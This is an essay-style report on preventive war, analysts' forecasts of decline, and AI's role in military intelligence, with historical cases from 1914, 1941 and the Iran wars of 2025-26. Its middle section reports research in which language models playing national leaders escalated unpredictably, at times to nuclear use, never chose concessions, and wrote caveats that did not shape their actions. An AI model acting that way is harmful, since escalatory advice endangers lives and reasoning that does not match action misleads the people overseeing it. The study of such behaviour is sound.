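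The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a January 2026 Pentagon plan to give leading AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel. If these personnel resemble the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the plan will move many of them from no experience of AI to a little, the level at which participants relied on it too readily.

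AI also increases the number of reports to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of AI-drafted reports contain a serious error. A reviewer with 100 reports and enough time to trace claims to their sources catches four of the five errors. If the unit starts producing 500 reports and the same reviewer, now in a hurry, catches only 40 per cent of the errors, 15 flawed reports get through instead of one, even though the model is as accurate as before. Any office that speeds up its drafting without adding reviewers faces the same problem.

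An analyst can preserve the doubt in a machine's estimate by recording the question she asked, the range of answers she received and the source for each important claim. The next reader can then repeat her work.

### From the report to the leader

A recorded doubt may go unread. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the target was a school, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information with one another. AI's role is disputed. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials thought AI an "unlikely" cause and suspected human error. The case is better evidence that a warning can fail to pass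 between offices than that a machine made a mistake.

A summary can leave out a doubt even if every office passes on its papers. The table shows the analyst's estimate as it moves through an invented chain of command.

| Stage | Wording | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 per cent, with answers from 35 to 80 | |
| Analyst's report | "The neighbour will likely have the stronger army by 2031" | The number and the range |
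| Commander's briefing | "We expect to lose our advantage by 2031" | That it may not happen |
| Leader's conclusion | "We have until 2031" | That 2031 was only the year in the analyst's question |

Each version in this chain is an honest and fair summary of the one before. American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so the analyst used the word correctly. But in the earlier example of an uncertain decline, the government attacked if it put the probability above 64 per cent. That threshold falls within the range, so the leader can't tell from the word "likely" whether the estimate is above or below it.

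Officials add certainty of their own. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO members and partner countries. The officials estimated the probability that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true a little under 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement.

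Overconfidence of that size could change the decision in the earlier example. A staff that reports a 90 per cent chance of decline would persuade the government to attack, but if such claims come true less than 60 per cent of the time, the government should wait. Friedman's questions had answers he could look up, and estimates of a future military balance may be calibrated differently. They are unlikely to be calibrated better, because officials almost never learn how such estimates turned out.

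Friedman also found that officials tended to overrate the probability of whatever statement they had to judge. A president who asks how likely a neighbour is to overtake her country may therefore get a higher figure than if she asked how likely it is not to and subtracted the answer from 100 percent. She can check for this by putting each question to a different group of advisers and seeing whether the two answers add up to 100 percent. Friedman found that about two minutes of training on overconfidence made officials' judgements noticeably more accurate.

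### Language models as advisers in simulated crises

A government can also ask a language model what to do. No public record shows how a model's advice has affected a decision to start a war, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which eight countries, all controlled by the same language model, chose military and diplomatic actions over two weeks. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models were more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

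In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games, some with a deadline and some without. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The models chose from descriptions of 30 actions and could not see the score Payne had given each one. Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, and a full nuclear exchange scored 1,000.

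The models played 21 games and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Nine games had no stated deadline but stopped after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a time limit that the models knew about. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Games won | No deadline | Known deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
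| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline, a little above the level at which nuclear threats begin, to 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games, or one of six if both sides of its game against itself count. If the type of game made no difference and the games were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Claude's median was around 850 with or without a deadline.

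Three games, all with deadlines, ended in a full nuclear exchange. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, scored at 725 and 950, but the simulation escalated them to a full exchange because it sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

Payne concluded that time pressure can overcome restraint that a model shows elsewhere, and that safety tests should therefore include deadlines. The evidence is suggestive, but the deadline was part of the scenario, so Payne could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the story. Several of the games with deadlines were about regime survival or fear of a first strike, while most of those without deadlines were about alliances or a shift in power. A better test would run the same crisis twice and change only the sentence about the time limit.

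The games about a shift in power come closest to preventive war. In all of them, models argued for acting before an opportunity closed. But Payne's scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been repeating the prompt. GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 450 in these games. A general warning that time was short apparently affected it less than a known final turn, although there were too few games to be sure.

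In Payne's games, the side that was behind at the deadline lost, but a real country whose advantage has passed still has its army and allies and can still negotiate. The deadline games are therefore better evidence about a leader who believes that this is the last safe year than about one who expects a gradual decline. They are still relevant to the second leader, because a summary like the one in the table of the invented chain of command can make a gradual decline look like the last safe year.

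The models never chose any of the eight actions that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of their choices. An adviser with this habit would be a poor guide for a state in decline, because the usual alternative to a preventive war is a settlement. The rules may partly explain the habit, because the side that chose the more escalatory action in each turn gained territory, so a concession usually brought an immediate loss.

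The models sometimes wrote down doubts that had no visible effect on what they did next. Before the last turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might conceal a real strike, but forecast only another threat. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. A president who reads caveats under a recommendation can't assume that the caveats affected the recommendation.

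These simulations cannot show how a real government would use a model. Payne's models played leaders, whereas people can reject an adviser's recommendation. The models had no generals or finance ministers to argue with, and no lives were at stake. They may also have responded as if the crisis were fiction, adding the dramatic turn that such a story seems to call for. Payne warned that 21 games were too few to establish all the findings, and developers have since released successors to all three models. The results show that a model's advice can change sharply with how someone frames the question, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI advisers would recommend war.

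### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to give leaders a probability with a range instead of a word or a date. The president in the invented case would then see that her staff's fifth-year estimate ranges from 20 to 60 per cent. She would learn still more from the remedy of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which is to set out several explanations with the probability and consequences of each. But overconfident people make their ranges too narrow, and a busy leader may look only at the middle of the range. Staffs can test their ranges on short-term questions, though good results there prove little about five-year forecasts.

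Traceable sources helped in the Chinese ship case, because officials could check the underlying intelligence and see that the chatbot had misread it. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later demanded investigations of that incident and of the school strike. They also wanted standards that would keep AI errors out of every circulated intelligence report. Human analysts have never met such a standard, and a more realistic rule would require every report to state where AI contributed and to link each factual claim to its source. Pentagon principles already call for AI systems to be traceable, but Schuler notes that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

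Sources are also less useful for checking a forecast than for checking a fact. Staff can use them to confirm that the neighbour has ordered 200 aircraft, but not to find out how much weight the model gave that order. The model's explanation may not describe how it reached its forecast.

A government that consults several models can learn whether the advice depends on the model. In Payne's alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic nuclear war and ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. But models can share a flaw. All three of Payne's models refused to make concessions, and models with similar training and sources can make the same forecasting errors. A leader who wants a war can also quote only the model that supports it. To prevent that, the staff could choose the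 models and write the questions before anyone sees the answers, and then report every answer.

Governments most often promise that humans will make the decision. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI after President Trump and Xi held a summit that month. The two presidents discussed AI when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America later reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

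Such an agreement, if both governments honour it, would rule out a machine that starts a war by itself. It would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because a human analyst circulated the report and officers prepared the operation. Human control also gives little protection if the person in control has no time or no independent information. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew could have held their fire, but they had less than a minute to decide and trusted the system. They shot the jet down, killing both men on board.

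A leader deciding on a preventive war has time to look for independent information. In the invented case, the president's chance of winning falls from 65 to 50 per cent over three years, or about 0.4 points a month. If she spends six months having a separate team rebuild the forecast from the original sources, she loses about 2.5 points by her staff's own figures. That is much less than the estimate's likely error, since even eight points would be modest for an estimate of this kind. The delay would be more dangerous if a rapid shift were a few months away, but staff who tell her this should have to show their evidence for the date.

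## Attacks made before a window closed: Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and the war on Iran in 2026

In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Japanese admirals had a similar deadline in 1941. In February 2026 President Trump's senior aides told him that Iran was unusually weak and that he had a rare chance to attack it. Readers can compare what the advisers forecast with what followed, but these cases cannot show how often leaders let such a moment pass, because all three governments went to war.

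### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

German officers watched the size of the Russian army and how quickly railways could bring it to the frontier. Russia was rebuilding after losing a war to Japan in 1905. In 1914 it adopted a four-year "Great Programme", which would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for new railways towards the German border. The German war plan allowed roughly six weeks to defeat France before most of the army turned east. If Russian troops could arrive in force sooner, Germany would have to fight the French and Russian armies at once.

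Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021) reprints some of the findings about Germany from William Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987), a study of how contemporaries judged Russia. Moltke told his Austrian counterpart in May 1914 that waiting would lessen their chances, because they could not compete with Russia in numbers. He also told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany was "still more or less a match" for its enemies, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later agreed that the balance had been shifting, saying that even with French support his country would have been clearly inferior to Germany and Austria until 1917 or 1918.

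Moltke had warned before that Germany's best chance for war was passing. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and 1909 he wrote that the opportunity was "unlikely to reappear under such favorable conditions". In December 1912 he told the Kaiser that war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", according to the diary of an admiral who was present, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The “War Council” (December 1912)*. Germany stayed at peace both times and still had a fair chance of winning in 1914. That should have made his colleagues cautious about the new date, although Germany's chances could also have been declining slowly. The Kaiser had a different date. In October 1913 he said Russia need not worry anyone for six years, because he had heard at second hand that the tsar thought war impossible until then.

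Wohlforth's evidence suggests that the Germans underrated the army Russia already had. The usual statistical index gave Russia 18 per cent of world power before the war. Wohlforth suggested that 10 per cent, with the difference going to Germany, would be closer to what contemporaries believed, though he admitted that any such percentage is somewhat arbitrary. Most German officials scorned Russia's existing forces in 1914, but Moltke was frightened by projections of Russia's future strength.

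In *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, Tessman, Peltier and Higgins suggest why the fear came on so quickly. They adjusted the Composite Index of National Capability to imitate how leaders learn. In their model, German leaders update their estimate of another state's power each year, giving new evidence of growth a weight of 2 per cent and their old estimate 98 per cent. If Russia's true share of power rose from 15 to 20 per cent, its perceived share would rise to only 15.1 per cent that year. The model also marks down a state's military strength for six years after it loses to a weaker enemy, as Russia did in 1905. Perceived Russian power jumps between 1911 and 1912, when this discount ends, so years of recovery seem to arrive all at once.

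The timing of that jump is partly built into the model. To test it, Tessman and colleagues collected 18 references to Russian power in German diplomatic documents from 1904 to 1913 and judged that 13 supported their version, three were ambiguous and two did not fit. The sample is small, and they judged it themselves. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would make a late correction of an old error look like a sudden shift in power.

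On 5 July 1914, a week after the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia, which Russia protected. On 29 July Moltke pressed the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, for mobilisation against Russia, in a memorandum published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914). He accepted that this would probably bring in France. Russia ordered general mobilisation the next day, and Germany declared war on 1 August. By then the army feared that waiting even a week would weaken Germany's position, in addition to its older fear about 1917.

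Historians still disagree over how much the older fear mattered. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts the standard view that Germany fought a preventive war, but finds that Russian and French leaders thought in similar terms. He also objects to how Fritz Fischer, the German historian who put the main blame on Germany, used documents. Fischer cited a memorandum of December 1912 to show that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war, but in it Bethmann Hollweg told the army and navy that he would not tolerate a press campaign for their armament plans.

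Dale Copeland replies that there is no real parallel with Russia and France. He argues that they mobilised because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good opportunity to fight one. In the terms used here, Germany's motive was preventive and its rivals' was preemptive. Stephen Schuker largely agrees with Copeland about Germany's responsibility but doubts that its fear of Russia had any foundation, because German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange, thinks the fear was not unreasonable, though better policies might have dealt with it.

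Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, argues instead that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Ambition and fear of decline are compatible motives, since a government may want to dominate its neighbours because it expects them to outgrow it. There is very strong evidence that army leaders feared decline. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, describes officers who wanted to fight before war "ceased to be a viable option". But the evidence is weaker that this fear decided German policy in July 1914. The admiral who recorded the 1912 meeting thought it had produced almost no results, and noted that Moltke had not proposed an ultimatum.

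Nobody can check the forecast for 1917, because the war changed the conditions it depended on. Russian troops entered East Prussia in August 1914, sooner than German planners had expected, and suffered a crushing defeat at Tannenberg within two weeks. Russia had a revolution in 1917, but the war had done much to bring it on. Germany lost about two million soldiers, its monarchy and part of its territory, which was worse than most of what Moltke could have feared from waiting.

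### Japan's oil and ships

The Japanese forecasts are easier to check, because officials put quantities and dates on them. Japan imported 88 per cent of its oil, according to RANE's *Remembering Pearl Harbor* (2014). In July 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands froze Japan's assets in response to its expansion in China and French Indochina, and the oil shipments stopped. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the country had enough oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war.

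At a conference before the emperor on 5 November, the government's Planning Board set out how a war would affect Japan's oil stock, which stood at 8.4 million kilolitres. The planners set aside 1.5 million as a reserve and assumed that Japan would capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

| Million kilolitres | First year of war | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the start | 6.9 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
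| Japanese production, including synthetic oil | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Shipments from captured oilfields | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Consumption | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Left at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

Without the captured oil, the same figures leave Japan with 2.25 million kilolitres after a year and nothing after about eighteen months, which matches Nagano's estimate. Even with that oil, Japan would have less than two weeks' supply above the reserve at the end of the second year, so the plan worked on paper only if nearly everything went right.

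The Japanese navy had a second deadline. Its planners believed they needed about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength to win a decisive battle in the western Pacific. In July 1940 Congress had approved an enormous building programme, and the navy projected how the ratio would change as the new American ships entered service.

| Year | Japanese fleet as a percentage of the American fleet |
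|---|---|
| 1941 | about 70 |
| 1942 | 65 |
| 1943 | 50 |
| 1944 | 30 |

Few senior officials disputed the trend, and many expected a long war. Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* reports that the army and navy officers in charge of operations had predicted a long total war before it began. The most explicit warning came from the Total War Research Institute, a government school for promising officials and officers. In the summer of 1941 its trainees, most of them in their thirties, formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would win at first, lose merchant ships faster than it could replace them, and finally be beaten, with the Soviet Union joining the war near the end. *The Blind Alley*, a blog essay by Friar Musings on the decision, says the institute found that Japan had no chance of winning.

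The trainees presented their results in late August to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo. According to participants' later accounts, Tojo replied that their work was only a desk exercise and that unexpected events decide real wars, as Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 had shown. On 12 October Konoe called his senior ministers to his home to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of war, according to JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records. He resigned within the week and Tojo succeeded him. On 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

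A forecast of defeat could push a government towards starting a war, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Japanese leaders valued a favourable settlement after early victories at 100, defeat at 0, and acceptance of the American terms, which included leaving China, at 15. Suppose they also thought they had a 20 per cent chance of the favourable settlement if they attacked in 1941 and a 5 per cent chance if they attacked in 1943. Attacking in 1941 would then have an expected value of 20, compared with 15 for accepting the terms and 5 for attacking in 1943.

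| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Attack in 1941 | 20 |
| Accept American terms | 15 |
| Attack in 1943 | 5 |

If the chance in 1943 had still been 20 per cent, Japan could have spent two years negotiating and kept the option of war. The forecast of American shipbuilding removed the value of waiting without changing the value of an immediate attack. A prediction of defeat in a long war could have stopped the attack only by persuading leaders that a short war was impossible too, which in this example means bringing the first figure below 15. Japanese leaders avoided that conclusion by relying on Germany. In November 1941 army and navy staff drafted a plan for ending the war in which Germany would force Britain to give in, and the United States would then lose the will to continue.

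The other way to stop the attack was to make peace more attractive, but the leaders were more rigid than the figures required. Unlike Russia's population or America's shipyards, the embargo that set Japan's oil deadline was something the other side could lift. RANE says the Japanese high command found submission to the pressure unthinkable. Tojo told the November conference he feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it simply waited. The embargo was meant to make Japan back down, but it also gave Japanese officers a date after which they could no longer fight.

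The forecast of relative strength was right in direction and, if anything, too favourable to Japan. At the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, nine Japanese aircraft carriers faced fifteen American ones. The oil forecast was wrong for its third year. Japan captured the wells and at first shipped home more oil than it had planned, but American submarines sank so many tankers that in 1944 it received less than a quarter of the 4.5 million kilolitres in the table. The institute's trainees, who had concentrated on shipping losses, made a much more accurate forecast. The Soviet Union entered the war in August 1945, a week before Japan surrendered.

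### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The firmest evidence available before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 was the measurement of Iran's uranium. International inspectors estimated that in May Iran had a little over 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or more bombs if enriched further. Deriving a deadline from that stock required assumptions about how fast Iran could build a weapon and whether it had decided to. On the day of the attack the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had begun steps to weaponise the uranium and could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months. He also said that Iran was preparing to produce tens of thousands of ballistic missiles within three years. To go from 2,500 missiles to even 20,000 in that time, Iran would have had to build almost 500 a month.

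American intelligence agencies shared the concern about the stockpile but not the conclusion about Iran's plans. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government called its attack preemptive. By the definitions used here it was mainly preventive, because the danger Israel described came from weapons that Iran did not yet have. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israel and the United States attacked again within about eight months, so the first war had at best gained them time.

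The argument for the second attack relied more on Iran's weakness. *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (Ynet, 2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that senior aides and Netanyahu told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. Iran's missile force was still large. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) describes it as the largest in the Middle East, with estimates of the pre-war stock ranging from 2,500 to 6,000 missiles.

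Days before the attack, Trump asked Gabbard whether a full-scale war was the right move. She answered by forecasting how Iran would respond, and military leaders also gave warnings. The attack began on 28 February, and the Americans and Israelis called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

| Warning before the war | Situation by late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Killing the supreme leader could bring a harder-line government to power | Khamenei was dead, and his son Mojtaba led a government that showed no sign of surrender |
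| Iran would probably try to close the Strait of Hormuz | The Revolutionary Guards were still attacking merchant ships there |
| Iran would strike American forces and allies | Iran had damaged American bases |
| The war would cause American casualties and strain weapons stocks | 18 Americans had died in combat-related operations, 756 were wounded, and munitions were under strain |

The account comes from people familiar with the meeting who spoke after the war had gone badly, when officials had an interest in being remembered as the ones who gave warning. Gabbard also reportedly warned that a new government might be more willing to build a bomb, and nobody outside Iran can yet tell whether she was right. Still, the main warnings were specific, and most proved correct.

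Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. In June the two sides negotiated a memorandum to reopen the strait and end the American naval blockade of Iranian ports. Reuters described its terms in *Iran Peace Deal Looms, New Military Action Flares Near Hormuz Strait* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards broke the memorandum within days, according to Ben-Yishai's *US and Israel dominate Iran's skies* (2026). By 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over, though talks continued, as Holland and Alashray reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes a second pause in August that also brought no lasting agreement. In September negotiators in New York were again exploring a deal to reopen the strait in return for an end to the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US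 and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

By the start of December the American government was describing the war as over, but the blockade continued. Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's top security council, called the blockade an act of war, said Iran was ready to break it, and threatened American-owned data centres in the Gulf. International Business Times' *Iran Has Two Demands From the U.S. to Return to Direct Negotiations* (2026) reports that Iran would return to direct talks only if the blockade was eased or frozen assets were released.

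Supporters of the attacks can point to the damage done. About a month into the war, American sources told Reuters that it had destroyed a third of Iran's arsenal and had probably destroyed, damaged or buried another third. Supporters can also argue that a government's intentions may change in a week while an enrichment plant takes years to build, so a state that waits for proof of a decision to make a bomb may learn of it too late. Iran might have recovered its strength and been much harder to attack in 2028, and because the war took place, nobody can show that this fear was groundless.

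Critics reply that the attackers compared the worst case for a future Iran with the best case for a war. If a third of Iran's missiles survived intact, it still had about 800 to 2,000, far more than it needed to threaten shipping. Ben-Yishai, an Israeli military analyst, wrote in October that the United States and Israel could fly over Iran almost at will but still could not make it surrender or give up enrichment. He thought another air campaign might weaken the government without toppling it. By August, according to Ynet, Trump was considering declaring victory if the strait reopened, even without the nuclear agreement he had wanted. An estimated 3,000 Iranians had been killed by then. Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a former national security official, called the outcome "predictable and predicted".

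### AI in the decision on Iran

Ynet's account attributes the competing forecasts to Trump's aides, Netanyahu, Gabbard and military leaders, and does not describe an AI forecast that influenced the president. One could still have done so, since analysts could have used a language model to prepare an assessment without telling its readers. RAND's AI system estimated the Iranian regime's chance of collapse for The Economist, but the estimate's publication is not evidence that it affected the decision to attack.

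The use of AI to fight the war is much better documented, both in the choice of targets and in the false report about the Chinese ship. A targeting system can help a commander find a missile launcher, but a president cannot use it to judge whether Iran will be stronger in three years or whether its government will fall after an air campaign. Planning software could influence that decision indirectly. If a simulation shows that aircraft can hit a thousand sites in a few days, a war may look quick and easy, even though the simulation leaves out the enemy's later response, such as closing a strait. It is not known whether this happened in early 2026.

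### Three ways to be wrong

A government can attack too early because it is wrong about the trend, about what the rival would do with its strength, or about what a war would achieve. Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of overtaking a state and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of using its strength to inflict a loss of 100. Waiting then has an expected loss of 25. A war causes a loss of 20 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of losing the 100 anyway, for a total expected loss of 40. The state should wait, but it would attack if it wrongly believed that the rival was certain to overtake it, that the rival was certain to use its strength once it did, or that a war would remove the danger.

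| What leaders believe | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 25 | 40 |
| The rival is certain to overtake | 50 | 40 |
| A stronger rival is certain to use its strength | 50 | 40 |
| A war would cost 10 and end the threat | 25 | 10 |

Japan's leaders were right about the trend. They may have misjudged American intentions. They assumed that the United States would fight even if they seized only British and Dutch territory, but President Roosevelt could not be sure that Congress would agree to go to war. Their clearest mistake was believing that early victories would lead to a tolerable peace. A more accurate count of American ships would not have corrected that belief and might have made them hurry.

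Whether Germany judged the trend correctly is impossible to settle, and Schuker and Jervis disagree largely about Russia's intentions. Moltke's figures covered how many soldiers Russia would have and how fast they could travel, but not what the tsar would do with them. Germany's mistake about war itself is clearer, especially if Lieber is right that German leaders expected a long and bloody conflict and chose it anyway.

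In 2025, Israeli and American officials had much the same evidence about Iran's uranium but disagreed about its intentions. In 2026, the main dispute inside the American government was about the consequences of an attack, and the pessimists have so far been right. A forecasting system that counted missiles perfectly would not have settled either dispute. The president in the invented case has a careful estimate of how strong her neighbour will be in five years, but her staff has not yet told her what the neighbour is likely to do with that strength, or where her own country would stand five years after attacking.

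## How often expected decline leads to war

Germany, Japan and the governments that attacked Iran went to war, but many leaders who see a rival growing stronger do not. In *Preventive War*, Levy (2011) gives examples of this restraint. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them, and during the Cold War it let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. Levy adds that he can think of no war for which fear of decline was a sufficient cause.

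### Counts of past wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, classified the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. Between 19 and 33 per cent of the wars qualified, depending on the rule used, and his best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The attackers in these wars had less than half the power of their targets, whereas states that attacked to change the existing order had at least twice the power of theirs.

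Lindley's databases do not record how imminent a threat was, so he could not separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. His rule can also miss preventive wars, because a state may both want to change the existing order and fear decline, as Japan did in 1941.

Most of the 23 were probably not preemptive. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, found only three preemptive wars among 67 since 1815: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera leaves out Korea and adds Hitler's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940. He objects to Reiter's conclusion that such wars almost never happen, arguing that a cause that contributes to three major wars in 180 years is worth worrying about.

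Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), considers shifts in power a potent cause of war and suggests that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses, from the Peloponnesian War to Suez, would not have started without a real or imagined window. He thinks imagined windows are far more common than real ones. He judges that Germany had no window in 1914 and that Japan's in 1941 was large, but not large enough to make war worthwhile. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991 are among the few wars he counts as successes.

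Richard Ned Lebow was more doubtful that windows cause wars. He published *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) while Americans were arguing over whether the Soviet Union would exploit a temporary lead in missiles. Germany did not attack Russia in 1905, which supports his doubts. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany had a much better chance against it then than in 1914. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow argues that states fight mainly for standing and only secondarily for security, and that the most aggressive states are rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony.

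Both scholars often use leaders' statements as evidence, but leaders may cite decline to justify a war they want for other reasons. Van Evera himself notes that Hitler relied on the argument about decline in 1939 to win over sceptical generals.

### The missing cases

A president who has just received a bad forecast needs to know how often fear of decline was followed by war. A count of wars can show only what share of them came after such fear. Even if all of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive, the risk would depend on how many times leaders feared decline in the same period, including the times they did nothing.

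| Occasions on which leaders feared decline, 1816–1997 | Share that led to preventive war |
|---|---|
| 46 | 50% |
| 230 | 10% |
| 2,300 | 1% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because wars are easier to find in the historical record than peaceful responses to expected decline. A war produces memoirs, inquiries and captured archives, while a minister who orders more ships after reading a worrying report leaves a memorandum that historians may never look for. Van Evera acknowledged the problem. He left out the obvious test of his theory, whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because collecting the data would have required a massive effort. He tested the theory on Japan, Germany and the United States instead.

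Statistical studies try to recover the missing cases by examining pairs of states in peace as well as in war, but their findings conflict. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that the preventive motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, did find an effect. They used a model to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war, since leaders act on what they expect as well as on present strength. When a state's expected chance of winning rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

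Bell and Johnson's measure is closer to the theory, but it is a researcher's forecast, not a record of what any leader believed. Levy points out that the standard data miss many of the changes that frightened governments, including Russia's railways before 1914, Egypt's purchase of Czech weapons in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme. Such errors tend to hide a real effect, so Lemke's result is weak evidence of no effect. Even if the effect is real, war could remain very unlikely. If a typical pair of states had a 1 in 2,000 chance of war in a given year and expected decline tripled it, there would still be no war in 1,997 of every 2,000 such years.

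Other studies ask which shifts are dangerous:

- Schub (2017), in *Unfair Fights*, argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger. A rival approaching parity is not especially dangerous on this account, which is mildly reassuring about the United States and China but not about a strong state facing a weak one that wants a bomb.
- *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds, in a theoretical model, that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The simple model used earlier treats a 30 per cent chance of a 60-point fall just like a certain fall of 18 points. The paper also extends Lemke's data on major powers from 1816 to 1992 and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.
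- Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, compares twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. He argues that war was likely if the declining state planned a quick war of manoeuvre, and that the shift passed peacefully if it expected a slow war of attrition. Twelve cases cannot settle the matter, but the idea fits Germany's six-week plan for defeating France.
- Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this is too strong, and fear of Egypt's new Czech weapons was one of Israel's main reasons for attacking in 1956.

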